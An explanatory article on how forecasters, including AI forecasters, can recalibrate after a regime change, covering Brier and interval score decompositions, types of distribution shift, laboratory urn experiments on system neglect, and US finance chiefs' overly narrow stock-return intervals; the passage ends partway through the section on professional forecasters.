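# How forecasters and AI systems should recalibrate after a regime-change year

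## Calibration, sharpness and how a regime change undermines a track record

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event, or a range that should contain a future quantity with a stated probability. One outcome can rarely show such a forecast to be wrong, since a forecaster who says 70% has allowed for a 30% chance that the event won't happen. People therefore judge forecasters by their track record, which compares many past forecasts with what happened. Weather services, central banks and AI forecasters all earn trust this way. AI forecasters are language models, usually with search and other tools, that estimate the probabilities of future events.

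A track record is a guide to the next forecast only if the next outcome comes from much the same process as the earlier ones. A regime is a period in which outcomes come from a roughly stable process. A regime change is a lasting change in that process, rather than one extreme outcome, and a regime-change year is a year in which such a change made earlier outcomes a poorer guide to later ones. Recalibration means changing stated probabilities or intervals so that they match outcomes again. The right correction depends on what changed and whether the change is visible in the record.

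### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 30% on a hundred occasions, the event should happen on about thirty of them. For prediction intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. A set of 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes.

Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to their being calibrated. The two aims can conflict. A forecast that puts all its probability on a single value is perfectly sharp but, as *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the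 G7 Economies* (2024) points out, probably badly calibrated.

A forecaster can easily be calibrated without knowing anything about the case at hand, by answering every question with the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal conclave, where forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. A forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% ones did. The second set of forecasts is still more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope might be.

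Gneiting and colleagues simulated the same contrast with continuous outcomes. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and stated the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always stated the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The two looked the same on a standard graphical check of calibration, but the climatological forecaster's prediction intervals were 41% wider and identical in every round.

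That forecaster also depends on the existence of a long-run distribution. Gneiting and colleagues note that in weather terms this corresponds to a stable climate. After a regime change, the old base rate is no longer even calibrated.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Scoring calibration alone can favour an uninformative forecast, so evaluators prefer a score that reflects both calibration and sharpness and that nobody can improve by misreporting. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the forecaster states its true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. Counting how often the more likely side won gives forecasters too little reason to be honest, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

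Forecasts of yes-or-no events are usually scored with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His ten example forecasts of rain score 0.095, compared with 0.21 for forecasting the actual frequency of 30% every time. Brier's own figures are twice as large, 0.19 and 0.42, because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together.

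The score splits into three terms. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let $p_k$ be the probability stated in group $k$, $w_k$ the share of forecasts in that group, $q_k$ the frequency with which the event happened there, and $\bar{y}$ the overall frequency. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average of $(p_k - q_k)^2$ over the groups, weighted by each group's share $w_k$. Resolution is the average of $(q_k - \bar{y})^2$ with the same weights, and uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

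*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the decomposition in two steps. Within a group, the average squared error is $q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2$, which rearranges to $(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. The first term is the reliability term. Averaged over the groups, the second term equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group frequencies $q_k$.

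Reliability measures how far stated probabilities lie from observed frequencies, so, despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likelier cases from less likely ones, and uncertainty depends on the events alone. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets the first two terms more practically, as differences in score. The reliability term is how much the score would improve if every stated probability were replaced by the frequency observed in its group. The resolution term is the advantage these corrected forecasts would have over always stating the base rate.

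Take ten days. A forecaster says 80% on five of them, and it rains on three. On the other five the forecast is 20%, and it rains on one. The overall frequency is 40%. Reliability is 0.02, resolution 0.04 and uncertainty 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.22. Always saying 40% would have scored 0.24, with reliability and resolution both at zero. (On the conclave, the uniform 1% scores 0.0099 and the better-informed list about 0.0085, so here the Brier score favours the forecast that a calibration check marks down.)

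The climate then turns wetter. Over the next ten days the forecaster again says 80% five times and 20% five times, but it rains on all five days in the first group and three in the second. The reliability term worsens from 0.02 to 0.10, while the uncertainty term drops from 0.24 to 0.16 because rain on eight days in ten is easier to predict than rain on four. These changes cancel, leaving the Brier score at 0.22. Ten days are far too few to establish any of these frequencies, but the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand, so a regime change may not show up in the total score alone. Paleka and colleagues warn more generally that Brier scores are not comparable across different base rates. A forecaster who knows only the base rate $b$ expects a score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance.

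Resolution stayed at 0.04 in the wetter period, so the forecaster could still tell the wetter days from the drier ones but gave them the wrong probabilities. This is the favourable case because statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution, as the forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert explain. If a regime change destroys the forecaster's ability to tell cases apart, adjusting the probabilities will not restore it.

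### The interval score

The interval score does for ranges what the Brier score does for events. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty for an outcome outside it, and lower is better. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$,

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0)$$

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds the same penalty to the score as ten units of width. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 to 20 as an 80% interval for next year's sales. The score is 10 if sales come in at 15, and 10 + 10 × 3 = 40 if they come in at 23.

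A forecaster who compares methods only by the coverage and average width of their intervals can choose the wrong one. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series whose volatility depends on its latest value, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals. All three covered 95% of outcomes to within a tenth of a percentage point. Intervals taken from the true distribution at each step averaged 4.00 in width and scored 9.55, where lower is better. A fixed interval that ignored the latest value was 5.45 wide and scored 16.09. The third method had the narrowest intervals on average, at 3.79, but scored 10.64 because its intervals shrank to a single point when the series was most volatile.

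*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) explains that such failures go unnoticed because errors in different circumstances can cancel and leave the average coverage correct. If the periods before and after a regime change are equally long, intervals that cover 95% of outcomes before it and 65% after it will cover 80% overall. Allen and colleagues split the interval score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration, much as the Brier score can be split. They also require 10% of outcomes to fall below a central 80% interval and 10% above it, which is stricter than requiring 80% coverage.

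### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a forecaster learned from and the data it now faces. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) starts by factoring the joint distribution of X (the information available when the forecast is made) and Y (the outcome) in two ways, as P(X|Y)P(Y) and as P(Y|X)P(X). The standard types of shift correspond to changes in different factors. A lender that predicts defaults from applicants' incomes and debts could face any of these shifts.

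*The base rate changes.* Defaults become more common, but defaulters and reliable borrowers each look as they did in earlier years, so P(Y) has changed while P(X|Y) has stayed the same. If the lender knows the new default rate, it can use Bayes' theorem to correct the probability for each applicant, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains.

*Changed inputs.* The lender now attracts younger applicants with lower incomes, but an applicant with a given profile is as likely to default as before. P(X) has changed while P(Y|X) has stayed the same. A model that was right for every profile needs no correction, but few models are, and one trained on hardly any young applicants may be badly wrong about them. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives sensor replacement and seasonal fluctuation as typical causes in time series.

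*The relation between inputs and outcomes*, P(Y|X), can itself change. For example, after interest rates jump, a profile that used to mean a 3% risk may mean 8%. The same 2026 paper lists outside interventions and regime changes among the causes. *Shift Happens* describes this type of shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. An AI forecaster is exposed to it after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The model can find new facts through search but may still interpret them using the old relation.

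*Changed volatility* affects quantities such as the lender's total losses. The expected loss given the inputs stays the same, but actual losses scatter more widely around it. Strictly, this is also a change in P(Y|X), but it is worth treating separately because the best single guess is still right and only the stated uncertainty is wrong.

Real changes mix these types, and data cannot always separate them. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) covers the case where new inputs have arrived but new outcomes have not. Under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a changed base rate from changed inputs. The lender who sees a different mix of applicants therefore cannot tell whether to apply the Bayes correction until some of the new loans are repaid or default.

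A correction fitted to the wrong period can also do harm. *Split the Labor* (2026) reports that a curve fitted on earlier data to recalibrate a prediction system slightly worsened its ranking of cases on later data, and attributes this to a shift in the base rate between the two periods. The scores did need correcting, since in one group the system had predicted 2% and the event happened in 9% of cases. The result shows that the earlier period was a poor place to learn the correction, but not that recalibration was hopeless, because it comes from one method fitted in one way.

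### Lasting change, slow drift and a single outlier

The four types describe what changed. How long the change lasts matters just as much, and forecasters can learn little about that from the first surprising outcome. A single outlier is an extreme draw from the old process, so the forecaster's 80% intervals will still cover about 80% of later outcomes and need little adjustment. After a regime change, forecasts keep missing at the new rate until somebody revises them.

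Slow drift is harder to notice than either. Suppose the mean of a normally distributed quantity rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each year while the forecaster keeps the same 80% interval. After one year, the interval still contains almost 80% of outcomes. After five years it contains 75%, and with only a few dozen outcomes the forecaster could not tell that drop from bad luck. After ten years it contains 60%.

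Web text behaves mostly like this. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate small language models on text from individual years and found that they did worse the further the test year lay from the training year, with the loss growing smoothly. They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated collections of tasks, and older test results predicted later performance steadily less well. Their text data contain one sharp break, in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in two others. It coincided with a decision by Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three, to cover more sites. At least part of that apparent regime change was a change in how someone collected the data. It is worth ruling that out first, before revising any beliefs about the world. (Statistical tests for a change come later.)

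### Two failures of the same interval

Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution, and a forecaster has its mean and standard deviation exactly right. The 80% interval runs from 1.28 standard deviations below the mean to 1.28 above it. Now suppose the process changes, but the forecaster keeps using the same interval.

If the true standard deviation doubles, the old limits lie only 0.64 new standard deviations from the mean, and coverage falls to about 48%. If instead the mean rises by one old standard deviation, the upper limit lies 0.28 standard deviations above the new mean and the lower one 2.28 below it, so coverage falls to about 60%. The table also shows the effect of different repairs, with the expected interval score in units of the old standard deviation.

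| What changed | Interval used | Coverage | Misses below / above | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | 80% | 10% / 10% | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation doubled | Original | 48% | 26% / 26% | 8.9 |
| Standard deviation doubled | Twice as wide | 80% | 10% / 10% | 7.0 |
| Mean rose by one standard deviation | Original | 60% | 1% / 39% | 5.3 |
| Mean rose by one standard deviation | 44% wider, old centre | 80% | under 1% / 20% | 4.8 |
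| Mean rose by one standard deviation | Original width, new centre | 80% | 10% / 10% | 3.5 |

After a rise in volatility, the interval needs to be wider, and even the best interval scores twice as badly as before because the quantity has become harder to predict. After a shift in the mean, recentring the interval fully restores the original score. Widening it around the old centre instead also brings coverage back to 80%, so a forecaster who checks only coverage would miss the remaining problem, which is visible in the score of 4.8 and the concentration of misses on one side. When volatility rises and the mean shifts together, the interval needs to be both widened and recentred.

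Meteorologists routinely make each repair. Gneiting and Raftery examined 48-hour forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, where the typical error was 3.30 millibars but the spread among the model runs suggested 2.13. To correct this, they discuss multiplying the spread by an inflation factor. Siegert subtracted 0.64 degrees from forecasts of European summer temperature that ran too warm by that amount. These were persistent faults of forecasting systems, though, and the archives were long, with about 16,000 records in the first case and 27 summers in the second. After a regime-change year, a forecaster has to choose between the same repairs with far less data.

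Stated probabilities for yes-or-no events allow a similar pair of corrections. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses one parameter to move all the log-odds up or down and another to stretch or compress them. In its example of a badly overconfident image classifier, the fitted correction turns a stated 99% into about 66%. The paper stresses that there is no general guarantee such a correction will last. A model that predicts defective parts can become miscalibrated when the supplier changes, as can one that predicts deaths in surgery when new treatments are introduced.

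### Why many misses can be one piece of evidence

Suppose a forecaster publishes twenty 80% intervals for the coming year, expecting about four misses, and ten miss. If the twenty outcomes were independent, well-calibrated intervals would produce ten or more misses only about once in 400 such years, so the result would be very strong evidence that the intervals were miscalibrated.

Outcomes in the same year are seldom independent. Suppose the intervals concerned quantities such as growth, unemployment, tax revenue and car sales, and there was an unexpected recession. Then the forecaster made one large mistake, about the recession, which caused all ten misses. If the correlation between any two misses is $\rho$, the variance of the number of misses among $n$ forecasts is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be under independence. With twenty forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is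 6.7, so the twenty outcomes carry about as much information on the miss rate as three independent ones. Ten misses are then only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected four, which is unremarkable. Adding more questions from the same year hardly helps, because at that correlation no number of them is worth more than 3.3 independent outcomes.

By the same arithmetic, a good record can be weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI forecaster in September 2024 that has to answer many questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible results, while a reckless one bases every answer on one candidate winning and looks brilliant about half the time. When evaluators compare many systems over one such period, the top scorer has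 quite possibly made a lucky bet of this kind. A record that looked excellent before the regime change may have rested on equally few correct guesses.

Shared causes also make the table above harder to apply. A recession pushes many outcomes in the same direction, so a single bad year produces the same one-sided misses as a lasting shift in the mean, even if everything returns to normal the next year. That year's misses alone can't show whether the mean has shifted permanently. For evaluating forecasters, Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods and moving both the forecast dates and the resolution dates. Otherwise the same election or pandemic can affect the results in every period.

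## How people revise their beliefs after signals of change in laboratory experiments

A forecaster cannot tell from one year of misses alone whether the underlying process has changed. In laboratory experiments, researchers have given participants a simpler version of this problem, for which Bayes' rule provides an exact answer. Participants overreact if they revise a belief by more than the rule prescribes and underreact if they revise it by less. They overreact in some experiments and underreact in others, depending on how clear the evidence is, how common change is and what the experimenter asks.

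### The task

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, designed the task that the later studies build on. A computer starts by drawing balls from a red urn, which holds mostly red balls. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a blue urn, which holds mostly blue balls. Participants see only the balls, and after each one they state the probability that the switch has already happened.

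Each setting combined a chance of a switch before any given draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) with a likelihood ratio, which measures how informative a ball is. With the noisiest urns, 60% of the balls in the blue urn were blue, compared with 40% in the red urn, so a blue ball was 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before one. Urns with a 75/25 split gave a ratio of 3, and those with a 90/10 split gave 9. This made twelve settings, and the screen showed the relevant numbers throughout.

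The 40 participants at the University of Chicago had typically taken three courses in mathematics or statistics. Each judged 18 sequences of ten balls and learned after every sequence whether and when the switch had happened. Massey and Wu paid them according to a proper scoring rule, much like the Brier score. Participants earned $11.62 on average, while someone applying Bayes' rule would have earned $14.23.

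### The Bayesian answer to one blue ball

In 1,000 hypothetical sequences with a 5% chance of a switch and the noisy 60/40 urns, the switch comes before the first ball in 50, and 30 of those produce a blue ball. In the other 950, the computer is still drawing from the red urn, but 380 also produce a blue ball. A participant whose first ball is blue should therefore put the probability of a switch at 30 in 410, or about 7%.

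With a 20% chance of a switch and the 90/10 urns, 200 sequences switch and 180 of them produce blue. Of the 800 others, only 80 do. The answer is now 180 in 260, or about 69%. In general, if $q$ is the chance of a switch, $d$ the likelihood ratio and $p$ the resulting probability, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times d$$

For later balls, let $O$ be the odds of a switch after the previous ball. The first factor becomes $(O+q)/(1-q)$, because the switch may have happened earlier or just now. A blue ball multiplies this by $d$ and a red one divides it by $d$. After two blue balls, the probability of a switch is 17% in the first setting and 96% in the second. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives 92% for the second, which is the answer when $q$ is 10%. A participant who says 60% in both settings overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

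### What participants answered

Massey and Wu compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule would give starting from the participant's own previous estimate, so that earlier mistakes would not count twice. The table gives median revisions in percentage points.

| Ball and setting | Bayesian revision | Participants' revision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, all settings | +15.8 | +8.4 |
| Blue, 2% chance of a switch, ratio 1.5 | +5.6 | +2.2 |
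| Blue, 20% chance of a switch, ratio 9 | +23.1 | +11.6 |
| Red, all settings | −2.8 | +0.1 |

Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction after a blue ball, but only about half as far as they should have. They underreacted in eleven of the twelve settings. After a red ball, which is evidence that nothing has changed, they hardly revised their beliefs.

### System neglect

Massey and Wu were more interested in differences between settings. Their hypothesis, system neglect, is that people attend to a signal more than to the reliability and stability of the system that produced it. It extends earlier work by Griffin and Tversky on coins with a 70% bias towards either heads or tails. People find four heads in five tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60, although the second result is stronger evidence of a bias towards heads. They respond to the proportion of heads and give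 too little weight to the number of tosses.

Someone who reacts to a blue ball in much the same way in every setting will relatively overreact where change is rare and signals are noisy, and relatively underreact where change is common and signals are clear. Because the prediction is only relative, it would still hold if people underreacted in every setting, as long as they underreacted more where change is common and signals are clear.

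The table fits this prediction if the shortfall is measured in percentage points, since it is 3.4 in the stable, noisy setting and 11.5 in the unstable, clear one. The pattern disappears if the shortfall is measured as a proportion of the prescribed revision, because participants made 39% of that revision in the first setting and 50% in the second. The evidence for system neglect therefore comes mainly from other analyses.

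One of these is a modified version of Bayes' rule that Massey and Wu fitted to participants' estimates. For a single blue ball it reads

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\alpha q}{1-\alpha q}\times d^{\,\beta}$$

For a Bayesian, α and β both equal 1. An α above 1 means a participant treats a switch as more likely than it is, and a β above 1 means the participant treats a ball as more informative than it is. Massey and Wu estimated a separate α for each chance of a switch and a separate β for each likelihood ratio. As the chance of a switch rose from 2% to 20%, α fell from 1.69 to 1.16, then 0.71, then 0.50. As the ratio rose from 1.5 to 9, β fell from 1.78 to 0.95, then 0.78. In effect, participants treated chances of 2% and 20% as about 3% and 10%, and ratios of 1.5 and 9 as about 2 and 5.5.

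Putting these estimates into the formula gives the answers that the model implies after one blue ball.

| Chance of a switch | Likelihood ratio | Bayesian answer | Answer implied by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 7% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7% | 11% |
| 2% | 9 | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 19% |
| 20% | 9 | 69% | 38% |

With complete neglect, every row of the last column would have the same value. The model implies overreaction in the stable, noisy settings, even though participants' individual revisions there were too small. These findings are compatible because the prescribed revision depends on the starting estimate. With a 2% chance of a switch and a ratio of 1.5, a blue ball should add 3 percentage points to an estimate of zero but 9 to an estimate of 20%. A participant's estimate can therefore start too high, rise by too little, and still end up too high. Red balls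 probably contributed to the high estimates, since participants failed to lower their estimates after seeing this reassuring evidence.

### The same evidence with a different question

Random errors could produce a similar pattern, because almost any mistake is an underestimate when the correct answer is close to 100%. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 other students sequences for which the Bayesian answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the Bayesian probability after three reds followed by three blues in a stable, noisy setting was about the same as after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, clear one. Participants still gave relatively higher estimates in the stable, noisy settings. Of 27 differences between pairs of settings, 23 went the way system neglect predicts. For 29 of the 32 students, a majority of their individual differences also went that way.

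In a third experiment, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball, for 9 cents per correct answer. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for a Bayesian. They changed their prediction on 16.1% of occasions, compared with 11.3% for a Bayesian, so overall they now tended to overreact.

In the most stable and noisy setting, participants first predicted blue when the Bayesian probability of a switch averaged only 11%, compared with 90% in the most unstable and clear setting. Someone trying to be right as often as possible should predict blue once the probability passes 50%. The 11% and 90% figures probably exaggerate the bias. In the noisy setting, 40% of balls are blue even without a switch, which may have led some participants to predict blue occasionally. In the clear setting, a first blue ball raises the probability for the next draw from 20% to 75% in one step,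 so even a Bayesian would not change at exactly 50%.

Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, provide more direct evidence that the question matters. Given the same signals, their participants underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. Fan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to participants using different rules of thumb in the two tasks. In their 2022 draft, they suggest that the gap may explain why economists' forecasts overreact to recent news while laboratory participants usually infer too little. A forecaster could therefore be too slow to accept that inflation has entered a new regime and still move next year's inflation forecast too far.

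### Does feedback help?

Massey and Wu's participants met a new setting in almost every sequence, so they had little chance to learn any single setting. Li and colleagues gave 240 students the same twelve settings, but each student stayed in one setting for 20 sequences and learned after each sequence when the switch had happened. The students still showed system neglect. Of 48 comparisons between settings, 43 went in the predicted direction over the whole session, and 40 did in the last four sequences.

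Li and colleagues averaged the errors instead of taking medians and found outright overreaction in the most stable and noisy settings. A minority who revised a lot would raise the average without affecting the median, so this finding does not mean that the typical participant overreacted.

Students earned $11.05 on average. A Bayesian would have earned $12.95, and someone who always said 50% would have earned $8.00. Earnings improved with practice for 131 of the 240 students, which is no more than chance would produce. The clearest gains came in settings with a likelihood ratio of 9.

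To explain this, Li and colleagues model participants as adding a fixed number of points after a blue ball and making another fixed adjustment after a red one. This can come close to Bayes' rule if the adjustments suit the setting. The best adjustment after a blue ball is 5 points when the chance of a switch is 2% and the ratio is 1.5, but 58 points when the chance is 20% and the ratio is 9. Someone who adds 25 points in both settings will overreact in the first and underreact in the second. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) found a similar habit in a different experiment, where the size of participants' revisions did not depend on their prior belief.

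Li and colleagues then worked out which steps would have earned the most on one sequence and applied them to the others from the same setting. With a ratio of 9 and a 2% chance of a switch, the best steps for one sequence earned an average of 76 cents on the others (standard deviation 7 cents). With a ratio of 3 and a 10% chance, they earned an average of 22 cents (standard deviation 59 cents). Students learned more in settings where the same steps worked across sequences.

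This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn from a regime-change year, because the year is a single sequence and the revision that would have been best in it may do badly next time. Li and colleagues suggest that organisations could wait before reacting to signals of change, so that feedback becomes more consistent, but they did not test this.

### Brain imaging and rival explanations

Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner. The chance of a switch was 1%, 5% or 10%, and the likelihood ratios were again 1.5, 3 and 9. On average, participants overreacted to noisy signals in stable settings and underreacted most often to clear signals in unstable ones. According to the fitted model, they treated a 1% chance of a switch as 3.7% and a 10% chance as 6.5%, and they treated likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 9 as about 2 and 3.5. Their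 sensitivity to both the chance of a switch and the likelihood ratio was closer to complete neglect than to Bayes' rule.

Another 60 people took part in two control experiments. In one, the urn never changed and participants only had to identify it, but they misjudged how informative the balls were in a similar way. This suggests that at least that part of system neglect is not specific to detecting change.

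In the main experiment, how much a participant distorted the informativeness of the balls did not predict how much they distorted the chance of a switch. In the brain scans, sensitivity to informativeness correlated with activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions, and sensitivity to the chance of a switch correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The second link is weak, with correlations of about −0.4 in 29 people, and neither link explains why people neglect the system.

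The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments with the final version, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*. One reviewer accepted that participants distinguish too little between settings but doubted that the study had found the reason. The reviewer argued that people reason poorly with probabilities stated as numbers, so the format might explain the result. Participants might also shift each stated number towards the average of those they had seen in the experiment, or report beliefs closer to 50% than the ones they hold.

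Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had found system neglect even when participants only predicted colours. That answers half of the objection about format, because those participants didn't have to give numerical answers but still read the settings as numbers. The experiment with matched answers better addresses the suggestion that answers are pulled towards 50%. The correct answers there were already between about 40% and 60%, so such a pull would have caused little error.

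The learning experiment bears on the remaining explanation because each student saw only one setting and so had no average of several settings to be drawn towards. The pattern still appeared, but it was somewhat weaker than in Massey and Wu's experiment, so the average may have played some part in theirs. Reporting effects also occur outside these experiments. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) shows that the way a question is asked can create an uninformative default that shifts reported beliefs, both in the laboratory and in official surveys of inflation expectations.

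### Surprises and distrust

A surprising signal can also make people doubt what they have been told about it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give the example of someone who gets a text asking for money from a sibling who rarely texts, and who may suspect a scam. In their model, a person gives some weight to the stated probabilities and the rest to an alternative account of where signals come from, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture.

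With complete trust, only the likelihood ratio matters, so a signal with a probability of 30% after a change and 10% without one should move beliefs as far as a signal with probabilities of 3% and 1%. Noor and Yang say that people overreact to surprises if the rarer signal moves them further from their prior belief, and underreact if it moves them less.

Suppose the prior probability of a change is 20%. If a person trusts the signals completely, either one raises it to 43%. If the person instead gives 10% weight to the possibility that the signal is pure noise, appearing 20% of the time whether or not a change has occurred, the common signal raises the probability to 40% and the rare one to only 29%. If that 10% weight goes to the possibility that the signal appears 20% of the time after a change and never without one, the rare signal has the larger effect, raising the probability to 57%,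 compared with 45% for the common one.

Noor and Yang prove that these two tendencies are asymmetric. Someone who suspects noise will underreact to surprises for every kind of evidence, but no alternative account produces overreaction for every kind. An account can lead someone to exaggerate evidence that favours the possible states in the same order and with the same relative spacing as the account does, but there will always be other evidence that does not fit this pattern.

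The proof assumes at least four possible states. With only two, as in the urn tasks, a person who suspects that the signals are perfectly accurate can overreact to all of them. The theorem also assumes that people follow Bayes' rule apart from their distrust, and the participants in these experiments may not. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which participants revised less on average when a signal was rarer, although its likelihood ratio was the same, so rarity seems to have made them more cautious.

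### When people overcorrect

People are most likely to overcorrect when a weak signal arrives in a stable environment, but experimenters have seldom tested very weak signals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Laboratory experiments usually find underreaction, which may partly reflect the signals that researchers chose. Augenblick and colleagues note that a literature survey lists over 500 similar experimental treatments from 21 papers, and that none used a signal weaker than a 60/40 split. The noisiest setting in Massey and Wu's experiments was also a 60/40 split.

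Even people who make too much of each weak signal may make too little of several together. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, report that individuals do not recognise two weak signals of a rare event as strong evidence for it. If an event has a 1% chance and each signal a likelihood ratio of 10, one signal raises the probability to 9% and two independent ones raise it to 50%. (Signals that share a cause, like many misses in one year, are worth less.)

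People also differ widely in how they update their beliefs, which averages don't show. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) tested for a range of updating biases and found all of them among the participants, in different combinations. For example, some people expect a run of similar outcomes to continue, while others expect it to reverse.

Advising people in general to revise less after a surprise would therefore help in some cases and harm in others. People tend to overrate evidence like one odd quarter in a noisy series that rarely changes, but they tend to underrate evidence like a clear break in a field where change is common, particularly when judging whether a new regime has begun.

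The experiments are a better guide to the direction of real forecasters' errors than to their size. Li and colleagues cite two studies closer to practice that also found system neglect, one on forecasting a continuously changing series and one on pricing decisions. But the urn tasks have only two regimes, the change never reverses, and feedback is quick and unambiguous. They also leave out motives. Massey and Wu suggest that a traditional retailer with a stake in the old regime may be slower to accept a change than an online competitor that profits from it.

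The largest difference between these experiments and real forecasting is that Massey and Wu told participants the chance of a switch and how informative each ball was. Economists, executives and language models have to estimate both, often from very few cases. If a forecaster has seen one regime change in twenty years, the probability of that record is 27% whether the annual chance of a change is 2% or 10%. The forecaster therefore has no good reason, from that record alone, to distinguish between the two rates, whereas a participant who is told the rate is making a mistake by treating 2% and 10% as nearly the same.

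## What professional forecasters did after real shocks

After a bad year, executives and economists have two things to revise: the central forecast and the width of the range around it. They can adjust one too much and the other too little, so the evidence on each has to be judged separately.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, studied 14,800 forecasts by US finance chiefs from quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2017. Each executive forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next year. They also gave an 80% interval, which in their view the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding.

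The executives' central forecasts averaged 5.0% a year, the same as the average actual return, but their 80% intervals contained only 31.5% of outcomes. The intervals averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 spans 40.6 points. The executives' answers implied a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 17.1 for actual returns. If returns were normally distributed, that difference alone would reduce coverage to 32%.

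None of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave an interval that included the following year's return of −47.2%. In the surveys up to mid-2011, which include the financial crisis, 37% of intervals contained the actual return. Only 24% did in the later surveys, so the crisis doesn't account for the poor record.

Boutros and colleagues tracked 4,643 forecasts through to the outcome and the same executive's next forecast a year later. After a miss, the new interval was about 2 points wider than the old one, an increase of almost 15% (13% to 16%, depending on the controls). The old intervals had averaged 12.3 points, so widening by this much still left an executive far short of 40 points. Among executives who had missed, the next interval contained the outcome 29% of the time for those who widened and 19% for those who didn't.

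After a hit, intervals narrowed by about 5.6 points, leaving a 7.5-point gap between the two groups. Much of this gap is probably regression to the mean rather than learning. Wide intervals are more likely to contain the outcome, and an executive who gives an unusually wide interval one year will tend to give a more ordinary one the next, whatever the market does. When Boutros and colleagues controlled for this, the gap shrank to 1.2 points. They acknowledge that this figure only compares the two groups, so it can't show by itself that intervals widened after a miss.

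### Widening on the side of the miss

The executives also responded to the direction of the miss. Boutros and colleagues measured the interval separately above and below the central forecast, so that a change in the central forecast would not look like widening. After a return above the interval, executives widened the upper part by 13% and the lower part by 6%. After a return below it, they widened the upper part by 16% and the lower part by 46%. These estimates account for changes in market volatility.

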